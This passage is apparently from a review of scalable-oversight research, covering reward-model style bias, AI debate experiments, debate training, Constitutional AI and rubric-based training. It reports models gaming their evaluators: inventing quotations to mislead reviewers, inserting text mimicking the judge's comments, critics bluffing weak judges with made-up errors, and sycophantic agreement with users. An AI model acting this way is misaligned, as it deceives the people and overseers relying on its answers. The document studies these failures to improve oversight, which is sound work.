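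The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but no part of the story. Wen and colleagues' appendix lists the same inputs for the task-specific reward model. A reward model with these inputs cannot check whether a quotation is real, so it can only respond to how the argument reads. In the invented example, this corresponds to a weight on truth close to zero.

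Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both the model and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. Training on the same general kind of human preference made the model better at the task when the evidence was available.

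They also tested the new model and prompts without restoring the missing text. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell, and they concluded that reward hacking had already disappeared. That conclusion depends on a strict definition of reward hacking, in which reward rises while accuracy falls. If the term means raising the score without doing better at the task, a rising reward with accuracy stuck near chance still looks like reward hacking. The comparison does clearly show how much having the full story mattered.

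Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because people with little time cannot check a long text for every answer. They said that judges in an earlier study of debate had also worked without the full story, and that common training software cuts long inputs short. They added that they had never rewarded or asked for deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper does not mention these choices and that the earlier judges had other help, such as a tool for confirming quotations. The argument that limited information is realistic is also hard to reconcile with the experiment's own evaluators, who had the passage.

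The critics seem right that we cannot infer from the reading results how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, since a competent developer would try to give both models the text they need. But the critics re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues did measure a rise in false positives for the models they trained, which shows what can happen when the reviewer that supplies the reward has no evidence. Kumar and colleagues' AI reviewers, which scored little better than chance without the source text, would provide a poor training signal for the same reason.

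This criticism applies less to the programming result, because passing two tests is at least some evidence that a program works. But the experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they did not test this. They do accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that products trained on user feedback have shown it.

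### Measuring style bias in reward models

A present-day reward model would create the same incentive if it put enough weight on style compared with truth. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies the two separately. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. In the easy comparisons, the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted. In the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

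One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. A short answer that correctly said it illustrates quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer false but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

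Leading reward models of the time chose the right answer in only 46.6% of hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing. Scores have since improved a great deal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a family of reward models and compared it with earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each model gave the right answer the higher score.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
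|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (2024) | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B (2024) | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

An experimental version of the last model reached 93.5% on the hard comparisons. Its developers credit better data. They trained the main models on 26 million preference pairs, filtered through a mix of human checking and AI labelling. In early tests, adding millions of unfiltered pairs barely helped. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

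Results on normal comparisons, where the answers match in style, matter as much as results on hard ones, because a reward model can improve on hard comparisons either by giving less weight to style or by getting better at recognising the truth. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also improved on normal comparisons, from the seventies to 95%, so it must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

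In 2026, Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on an older public dataset and found almost the same weakness as in 2024. The model scored 87.6% on easy comparisons and 42.4% on hard ones. They then estimated how each training pair affected the two scores, reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. The hard score rose by 14.2 points, but the easy score fell by 14.0 and the normal score fell slightly. The retrained model was less influenced by style but no better at recognising truth. A more detailed set of targets gave a better balance, raising the hard score by 10.2 points and lowering the easy score by 5.6.

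### What newer reward models still get wrong

High scores on one test don't rule out bias elsewhere. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of answers from arena votes in which people preferred one answer and style favoured the other. A 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 reward model agreed with the voters on only 22.9% of the pairs, and one based on Mistral 7B on 20.3%. The pairs are atypical by design, because they exclude every vote in which people's choice matched the style, and the researchers did not test the strongest Skywork model. Still, both models preferred the answer that style favoured in more than three quarters of the pairs, so they followed style much more strictly than the voters did.

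Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did include that strongest model among the five they examined in *One Bias After Another*. They had a language model pad correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to about 477, without changing the answers. An older reward model scored correct solutions above wrong ones much more often when the correct ones were padded. Several newer models did so less often, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

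When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to wrong answers, all five reward models scored them lower than wrong answers stated directly, even though the hedge was appropriate. Adding it to correct answers instead lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. A model trained on these scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it is right.

Reward models also often favoured answers that agreed with the user. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and the strongest Skywork model did so in 31%. Ignorance doesn't explain these failures, because the models could identify the right answer.

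Some of these biases are fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to length or hedging and removed it, which weakened the bias with little loss of accuracy on a general test. The method did not work for agreement, because removing the direction for agreement also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the padded, flattering or vague version was rejected, which modestly reduced disagreement with people, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

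The editing method in *BiasReducer* adjusts only the last layer of a reward model, and raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 52.5% to 60.8%. Models trained with an edited reward model produced less padding and less sycophancy at about the same quality. Claude Sonnet 5, another language model, judged quality, so it is less clear whether the answers also became more accurate.

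## Judging a debate between two AI systems

Wen and colleagues' reading model invented quotations, and nothing in its training pointed them out. Debate adds a second AI system that benefits from pointing out such fabrications. In the usual version, researchers assign each debater one of two candidate answers. The debaters, often two copies of the same model, then write short speeches over a fixed number of rounds. They may reason privately first, but the judge reads only the speeches. In training, the debater whose answer the judge picks gets the reward.

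Lying should be harder than refuting a lie because a false answer needs supporting claims, at least one of which must be false or irrelevant. The debater defending the answer has to make every claim look sound, while the opponent only has to show that one is flawed. The judge also has less to do, since they rule on one disputed step instead of assessing the whole answer.

Training AI systems through debate can reward honesty even if the judge is sometimes wrong. Suppose two equally skilled debaters can choose which answer to defend, and the judge sides with the true answer with probability p. If p is 0.6, defending the truth wins 60% of debates, so training favours it, although anyone relying on the verdicts would still be wrong 40% of the time. If p is 0.4, training favours lying. Most experiments use debaters that haven't been trained on the judge's verdicts, so they are better evidence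 about the verdicts than about what training would produce.

The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and has no opponent. Researchers normally assign it the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. If the judge accepts right answers at a rate a and wrong ones at a rate b (the false positive rate), then

accuracy = (a + 1 − b) ÷ 2.

Judges score 50% if they believe every consultant, or if they accept right and wrong answers equally often. This makes consultancy fairly easy for debate to beat. A judge who answers alone is harder to beat, and a judge who reads the source is harder still.

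### Debate as a way of delivering quotations

The first tests used human writers in place of AI debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had 14 writers read stories of about 5,000 words from the collection that Wen and colleagues later used. The writers argued for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 crowd workers, had 90 seconds with the story to choose between two answers. In some rounds they saw only the story, in others they also saw the quotations, and in others they saw the story, the quotations and the arguments.

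The workers did best with the story and the quotations, and worst with the story alone. Adding the arguments didn't help. Workers who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no difference.

One possible reason was that neither side had responded to the other's argument. The researchers therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), gave judges five minutes and kept only the better half of the judges from a pilot. Judges with the story and quotations answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% incorrectly. Judges who also had the arguments and counter-arguments answered 72.2% correctly and 20.7% incorrectly. In both cases, judges abstained on the rest. The differences were not statistically significant, but neither suggested a benefit.

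Results improved in later experiments, where the judge saw only the passages of the story that the debaters chose to quote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues obtained positive results with AI debaters too.

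Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on nine sets of questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of equal or lower ability judged. Three of the sets came with an article that only the debaters could read, and a tool checked whether their quotations were genuine. On these sets, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. All but the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, were also more accurate with debate than with no help. But every judge was most accurate when it could read the article itself.

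Five other sets covered subjects such as maths, logic and general knowledge, and had no article to hide from the judge. Debate still beat consultancy on these sets, but its advantage over a judge working alone mostly disappeared. Compared with judging alone, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, less accurate.

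In the reading experiments, debate helped largely by supplying evidence. When nobody has time to read the source, opponents may still be useful for choosing quotations, because each has a reason to look for the passage that hurts the other's case. But a reviewer who can read the source should do that first.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) helps separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of letting each side answer the other. On hard questions, judges were right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without responding to each other, and 65.7% with debate. More than half of the improvement from one consultant to debate therefore came from hearing a second side. On easy questions, judges did almost as well with two consultants (82.2%) as with debate (82.5%).

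Assigning sides is also artificial, since a model in ordinary use argues for the answer it has chosen. Kenton and colleagues therefore separately examined cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended its own answer. Judges believed consultants about as readily when the consultants were wrong as when they were right. With an opponent present, judges caught many more of the wrong answers and rejected slightly more of the right ones. On the article questions, however, judges were more accurate overall with consultancy. This can happen when a model is usually right, because a judge who always agrees with it will usually be right too.

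### What people make of AI debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people without any source text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, and about half of them started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

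In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where participants could question a single AI system, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The two groups started with different accuracy, which complicates the comparison. The debate group began below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had only made people unsure enough to guess. That would account for roughly half of the gain. Another condition suggests that the debates did more. Its participants also read a debate, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before they began a group discussion. This gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but guessing cannot easily explain it. The discussion added nothing further. Combining people's separate answers worked better, and when the researchers weighted votes by confidence,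 the accuracy of group decisions rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was just short of statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the facts were probably in these models' training data, so a debate gave them less new information than it gave people, and a persuasive debater could still talk them out of a right answer.

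In both the debate and consultancy conditions, half of the arguments participants read were for something false. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) examined whether a debater can win through presentation when both sides draw on the same facts. They built 68 debates from four detective stories. In each debate, one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Both had to keep to the facts of the story. The human judges saw the debate but not the story.

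For each story, the researchers made an ordinary debate, then rewrote one side's later speeches to use one of four kinds of rhetoric: anchoring on early information, fallacious reasoning, jargon or extra length. The opponent's speeches stayed the same, and the rewritten side was correct in half of these debates, so the result comes close to measuring the effect of wording alone. It doesn't isolate wording completely because the longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason.

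Across 369 people, the rhetoric moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the gap between two estimates from a statistical model, in which the first speaker won 69.3% of verdicts when it used the rhetoric and 52.0% when its opponent did.

In the actual votes, the first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts with no added rhetoric, 66.9% when it used rhetoric and 49.7% when its opponent used it. In this sample, rhetoric helped second speakers a great deal but did not help first speakers. Only 72 people judged a debate without added rhetoric, so the 70.8% figure is imprecise. The pooled shift is better supported than any claim about which speaker benefits. None of the four kinds of rhetoric had a significant effect alone, although the estimates were all between 7 and 11 points.

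The 8.6-point figure probably overstates the effect of persuasive writing in general, because the researchers selected rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge. Before the study, six AI models judged every rewritten debate. The researchers kept a rewrite only if at least one model switched to the side with the rhetoric and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated another. The figure is still relevant to training debaters against an AI judge, since that would select for much the same kind of rhetoric.

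People found the culprit only about 52% of the time, and they did no better in the ordinary debates. The most confident people were right less than half the time. In Carro and colleagues' study, by contrast, greater confidence was associated with greater accuracy.

Of the people who explained their verdict, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Some of this difference comes from which case people judged, since 53 of the 56 who relied on physical evidence had one of the two easier cases. In one of these, a necklace theft, they were right much more often than the others (85% against 25%), but in the other they were right slightly less often (63% against 76%).

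Paying attention to physical evidence did not protect people from the rhetoric either. When one debater used rhetoric, 69% of the people who cited physical evidence chose that debater, compared with 62% of all those who gave an explanation. A debater can also present physical evidence persuasively, and these judges had no story to check for what the debater left out. People who correctly identified the side using rhetoric chose that side less often than others did (48% against 63%). But they were no better at finding the culprit, perhaps because the side using rhetoric was right as often as it was wrong.

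### Critics that know more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a format in which neither debater has to defend an answer it considers false. One AI model, the proposer, solves a task and argues for its solution. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, which sees the whole task and the solution, then judges whether the solution is right.

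The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. The researchers scored the judge separately on right and wrong solutions with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

For wrong solutions, P is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, R is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects, and F1 is the harmonic mean of P and R. The macro-F1 is the average of this F1 and the F1 for right solutions. A judge that approves everything gets a poor macro-F1 even if most solutions are right.

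The table compares debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its own solution without a critic. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself instead of only repeating what it had read.

| Debaters → judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
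| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges checked less once they had a critic's opinion to read. They tended to summarise the objection as testimony instead of testing it. Since the weaker critic and the reduced checking occurred together in both pairings, the experiment can't show which one mattered. The successful pairings also used the more capable models, which may explain both differences.

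Where debate helped, it lowered the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points and hardly changed the rate at which judges rejected correct solutions. The critic could offer something specific to test, such as an input on which the program would fail. On the programming problems, judges who read two independent proposers, instead of a proposer and a critic, did no better than with one proposer, because the second added advocacy but no checking. A simpler prompt for the first pairing reduced the gain to 7.3 points.

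Replies between the debaters rarely changed the verdict. Judges who read only the solution and the critic's first response reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that cutting debates from three rounds to one did not significantly affect accuracy. When a developer wants a single verdict on a finished answer, one independent critique appears to provide most of the benefit of a full debate at lower cost.

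### Training on the judge's verdicts

Debate was originally meant as a training method, and its effects may differ when models learn from thousands of verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on verdicts from a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The judge did not see the answer key, which the researchers used only for measurement.

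In ordinary RLAIF, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward, r, was the share of favourable votes. In debate training, the same model also played a critic that wrote a short response to the solution. The solver received r and the critic received 1 − r, so each gained what the other lost.

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth:

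MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. The hypothetical reviewer from the first section, who was correct 86% of the time but accepted half of the wrong answers, has an MCC of only about 0.35.

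Under RLAIF, the judge's MCC fell steadily as training continued. Rewards kept rising while the solutions became less accurate, a clear case of reward hacking. The model learned to write authoritatively, to declare problems flawed and to insert comments made to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

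With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for RLAIF and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. Debate thus closed 45% of the gap between RLAIF and the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

In absolute terms, this is only about two percentage points. The stability matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

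Some of that stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the same number of steps optimized the solver less against the judge. Slower learning would delay reward hacking even if the critic were useless, but it doesn't readily explain the higher peak.

The result also depended on limiting the length of the critic's responses. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think models trained by debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic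 learned to win with spurious objections.

Even with word limits, the critic did not become a reliable guide to the truth. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it was rewarded only when the solver lost. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and restricting it to 50 words, the critic often made up quotations and errors, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply then improved the judge's verdicts, although an extra round had made no difference with the stronger judge. The solver's replies relied heavily on emphasis and accusation, so more measured language from either side does not explain the improvement.

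The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side without a critic. Reward hacking set in faster than under ordinary RLAIF, because the judge chose between the solutions for reasons other than correctness. A second text seems to help the judge only if it contains information about the first.

### Arguments too long to check

A critic with 150 words can point out a bad step if it can locate the step. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a harder case, now called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater makes a dishonest argument that its opponent has no efficient way to refute. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may detect that the conclusion is false but be unable to locate the wrong step. If it has to pick one step for the judge to inspect, it has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the error. If each step rests on another 100, and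 each of those on 100 more, the chance falls to one in a million. The judge sees the opponent repeatedly object to steps that turn out to be correct.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a partial answer. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other estimates how likely each of them is to be true, so it doesn't have to locate the error. The method works for problems whose breakdown is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts do not overturn the conclusion. Its guarantees hold on average over many questions, not for each one, and the honest side's winning strategy may depend on what its opponent does. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) set out to remove both weaknesses in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

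In Li and colleagues' protocol, one debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. If her opponent, Bob, shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors in the parts, she loses. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats on that claim. After a set number of rounds, a person judges the small claim that remains.

Their example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do, when in fact no more than half do. She must then be wrong about at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from the two thirds she named, his chance of hitting a false one is

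(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

Bob doesn't need to know in advance which claims are false. If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. In that case, he can win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

The general measure of this sensitivity is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds case. Bob can calculate how often to pick each smaller claim to have at least a 1/ρ chance of finding a false one. Over d rounds, his chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 papers per claim and three rounds, the tree has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. Bob's chance in each run of the debate is at least 1/4³ = 1/64, so about 190 runs would catch Alice with 95% probability.

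Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgment only to get verdicts.

These proofs assume that the final human judgment is correct. Liu and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt this, because people judging fairly short debates leaned towards the side that used rhetoric. A small factual claim should be easier to judge than a whole detective case, but nobody has shown that breaking a question down removes this weakness. The protocol also excludes arguments in which every step must be correct, such as long mathematical proofs, though a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. The protocol suits judgments that rest on many independent pieces of evidence and would not change if a few of those pieces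 were wrong.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about whether debate helps comes from what each experiment compares it with. Judges usually do better with debate than with a consultant who has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Results are mixed when debate is compared with a judge working alone, and in the article experiments, judges who could read the article did better than judges who were given a debate.

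Experiments also differ in what the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues' human participants knew little about the topics and the debaters knew a lot, so even an unchecked debate could teach the participants something. The AI judges in that study already knew most of what the debaters knew. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the judge had everything it needed to check the answer but could miss an error, and a better critic showed it where to look.

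Liu and colleagues' participants also lacked information, since they hadn't read the stories, yet the debates hardly helped them. This is probably because both debaters had to use true facts and disagreed only about what the facts meant, which left little for an opponent to expose. An opponent can refute a false claim about a document or a program by pointing to the document or running the program. It has nothing comparable to point to when the other side draws the wrong conclusion from selected true facts.

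The positive results may also be partly due to the debaters' existing honesty. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers had trained their debaters to be honest, which may have handicapped the ones arguing for wrong answers. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, cite earlier findings that models argue more effectively for what they already believe. A model trained only to win might lose that handicap, and the example of the critics that learned to bluff a weak judge suggests this could happen quickly.

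Jiang and colleagues propose to stop rewarding models for winning. Two AI systems that disagree look for the specific point that causes their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge then reads the discussion and decides. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

The improvement relies on the AI systems cooperating in good faith, which an overseer may be unable to assume. The researchers' theoretical model also assumes that when the two systems agree, the judge almost always accepts their answer. Accuracy then depends mainly on the two systems and only weakly on the judge. If both systems settle on the same wrong answer, neither will point out the error to the judge.

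## AI judges that apply written principles

A developer can give a single AI judge a written principle and have it choose the answer that fits better, whereas debate needs a second AI system to criticise the first. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described the best-known version, which they developed at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They wanted to train a chatbot to turn down harmful requests and explain why, without using human ratings of harm. They replaced those ratings with a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, but people still rated helpfulness.

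### From draft to trained model

The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answers a prompt written to provoke a harmful reply, and the researchers then tell it to identify ways its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes this critique and then revises its answer. It goes through this cycle four times for each prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then train a fresh model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

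Next, this new model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge compares them using one principle from a second list of 16. The researchers record the probability the judge assigns to each answer, so a label can be 80% to 20% instead of only naming a winner. They collected 182,831 of these comparisons about harm, added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and fitted a reward model to both. The rest of training proceeds as in RLHF.

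| Step | What the model reads | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The user's request | Sources, apart from what it remembers from training |
| Critique | The request, the draft and one principle | Anything outside the conversation that could confirm or refute the draft |
| Revision | The same, plus the critique | Any check on whether the critique is right |
| Comparison | The conversation, one principle and two answers | Sources for either answer |
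| Reward | The conversation and one answer | Sources, the principle and the judge's reasons |

The method achieved its main aim. Crowd workers found the resulting models less harmful than similarly helpful RLHF models. The workers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, which favored models trained to explain their refusals.

Bai and colleagues found that the model's critiques of its own drafts were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example, about stealing from a grocery store, the model raised a concern about young children in its fourth critique, although nobody had mentioned any. The revisions were usually less harmful anyway, and large models did nearly as well when they skipped the critique. A plausible critique is therefore weak evidence that the model has found what was wrong with its draft.

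Another example shows how a false statement can escape notice. A user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app it has made up, called VeryEasyHack. The critique is that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, with no mention that the app doesn't exist. The revision drops the app along with the rest of the advice. If the request had been harmless, these objections wouldn't have applied, and the made-up app could have stayed in the answer.

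### An invented citation, step by step

Suppose the principle is "choose the response that is more helpful, honest and well sourced", and a user asks whether magnesium helps people fall asleep. The draft response says yes and cites a nonexistent 2019 trial with 412 participants.

The critique approves of the specific source but notes that the answer leaves out side effects. The revision adds them and keeps the trial. In the comparison, answer A is this revised version. Answer B says that the evidence is mixed, admits that it can't name a good trial, and suggests asking a pharmacist. Judged by its text, A is more helpful and better sourced, and nothing in it sounds dishonest. Say the judge gives A a log-probability of −0.3 and B one of −1.7. The label is then

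P(A) = e^(−0.3) ÷ (e^(−0.3) + e^(−1.7)) ≈ 0.80.

A reward model that fits this label exactly scores A higher than B by ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20), or about 1.4. If many comparisons go the same way, the reward model learns to score answers higher when they name a trial and give a sample size, and training makes such details more common. The honest answer loses the comparison because it includes caveats about what isn't known. Hedged answers often lose with human raters too.

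Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge reason in writing before it chose. The judge then usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer, so they limited the probabilities in its labels to between 40% and 60%. In the magnesium example, that would cut the difference in scores to ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40), or about 0.4. A single wrong label would do less damage, but it would still reward the invented trial.

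A capable judge might catch the invented trial because it remembers the research on magnesium or finds the details suspicious. Memory is more likely to help with a famous paper than an obscure one. Rewriting the principle as "choose the response whose sources are real" would point the judge to the right question, but the judge still couldn't look up the trial.

### Principles a judge can apply from the text

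Whether a judge can apply a principle depends on where the relevant facts are.

| Criterion | What the judge needs |
|---|---|
| Contains no insults | The text |
| Is polite and not preachy | The text |
| Names a source | The text |
| The source exists and supports the claim | A search, and the source itself |
| The code works | A way to run it |
| Sounds as certain as it should | Knowledge of how likely the answer is to be right |

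The third and fourth rows are easy to confuse because a judge that has confirmed that a citation is present may appear to have checked the sourcing.

Only two of the 16 principles for comparing answers in the 2022 paper mention honesty, and none mentions accuracy. The 16 principles for critiques mention neither. Most of the principles are about harm, and several are about manner. Under one, the judge should prefer the answer closer to how a wise and peaceful person would talk. These principles suited the project because a judge can recognize an insult or instructions for theft from the text alone. But harm isn't always recognizable that way, since calm, caring medical advice can contain a dangerous dose.

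Models also did all the checking of individual answers against the constitution. Crowd workers compared the finished models in conversation but didn't check answers against each principle. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research and that a wider group should redevelop them. Stricter honesty rules would be an improvement, but a judge that sees only the conversation could enforce them only against dishonesty that shows in the text.

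Training can go too far even when it targets a model's manner. Some overtrained models became too harsh, or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. A judge that looks for kindness may reward this phrase because it is kind, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Rewriting some principles to discourage preachy answers seemed to help.

### Training against rubrics

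In rubric-based training, the reward comes from an AI judge's marks on a rubric written for each request. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a common formula for the reward:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K),

where s is 1 if the judge considers a criterion met and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight.

A hypothetical rubric for a question about fever medicine gives a weight of 4 to stating a dose and 2 each to listing side effects, saying when to see a doctor, and citing a source. An answer that gives only the right dose scores 0.4, while one that gives a dangerous dose and covers everything else scores 1.0, because any stated dose meets the first criterion. If that criterion includes the correct dose, the rubric supplies the evidence the judge needs to check the answer's dose. But the dangerous answer still wins, by 0.6 to 0.4, because its other points outweigh the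 error.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes a similar problem in medical consultation to adding up criteria in this way. During training, the model's score for coverage rose by five points, while its score for appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting value. The decline appeared only on criteria kept out of training, so a developer watching the training score would have seen only improvement. The researchers then showed two AI judges answers from before and after training, without a rubric. One judge preferred the answers from before training in about two thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all of them.

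*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same reversal for another medical model. A panel of leading AI models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained model had learned to satisfy the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric left out, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. The reversal shows that a higher rubric score can go with answers that the same kind of judge likes less without the rubric. It doesn't prove which version was better for patients, because AI judges made both comparisons.

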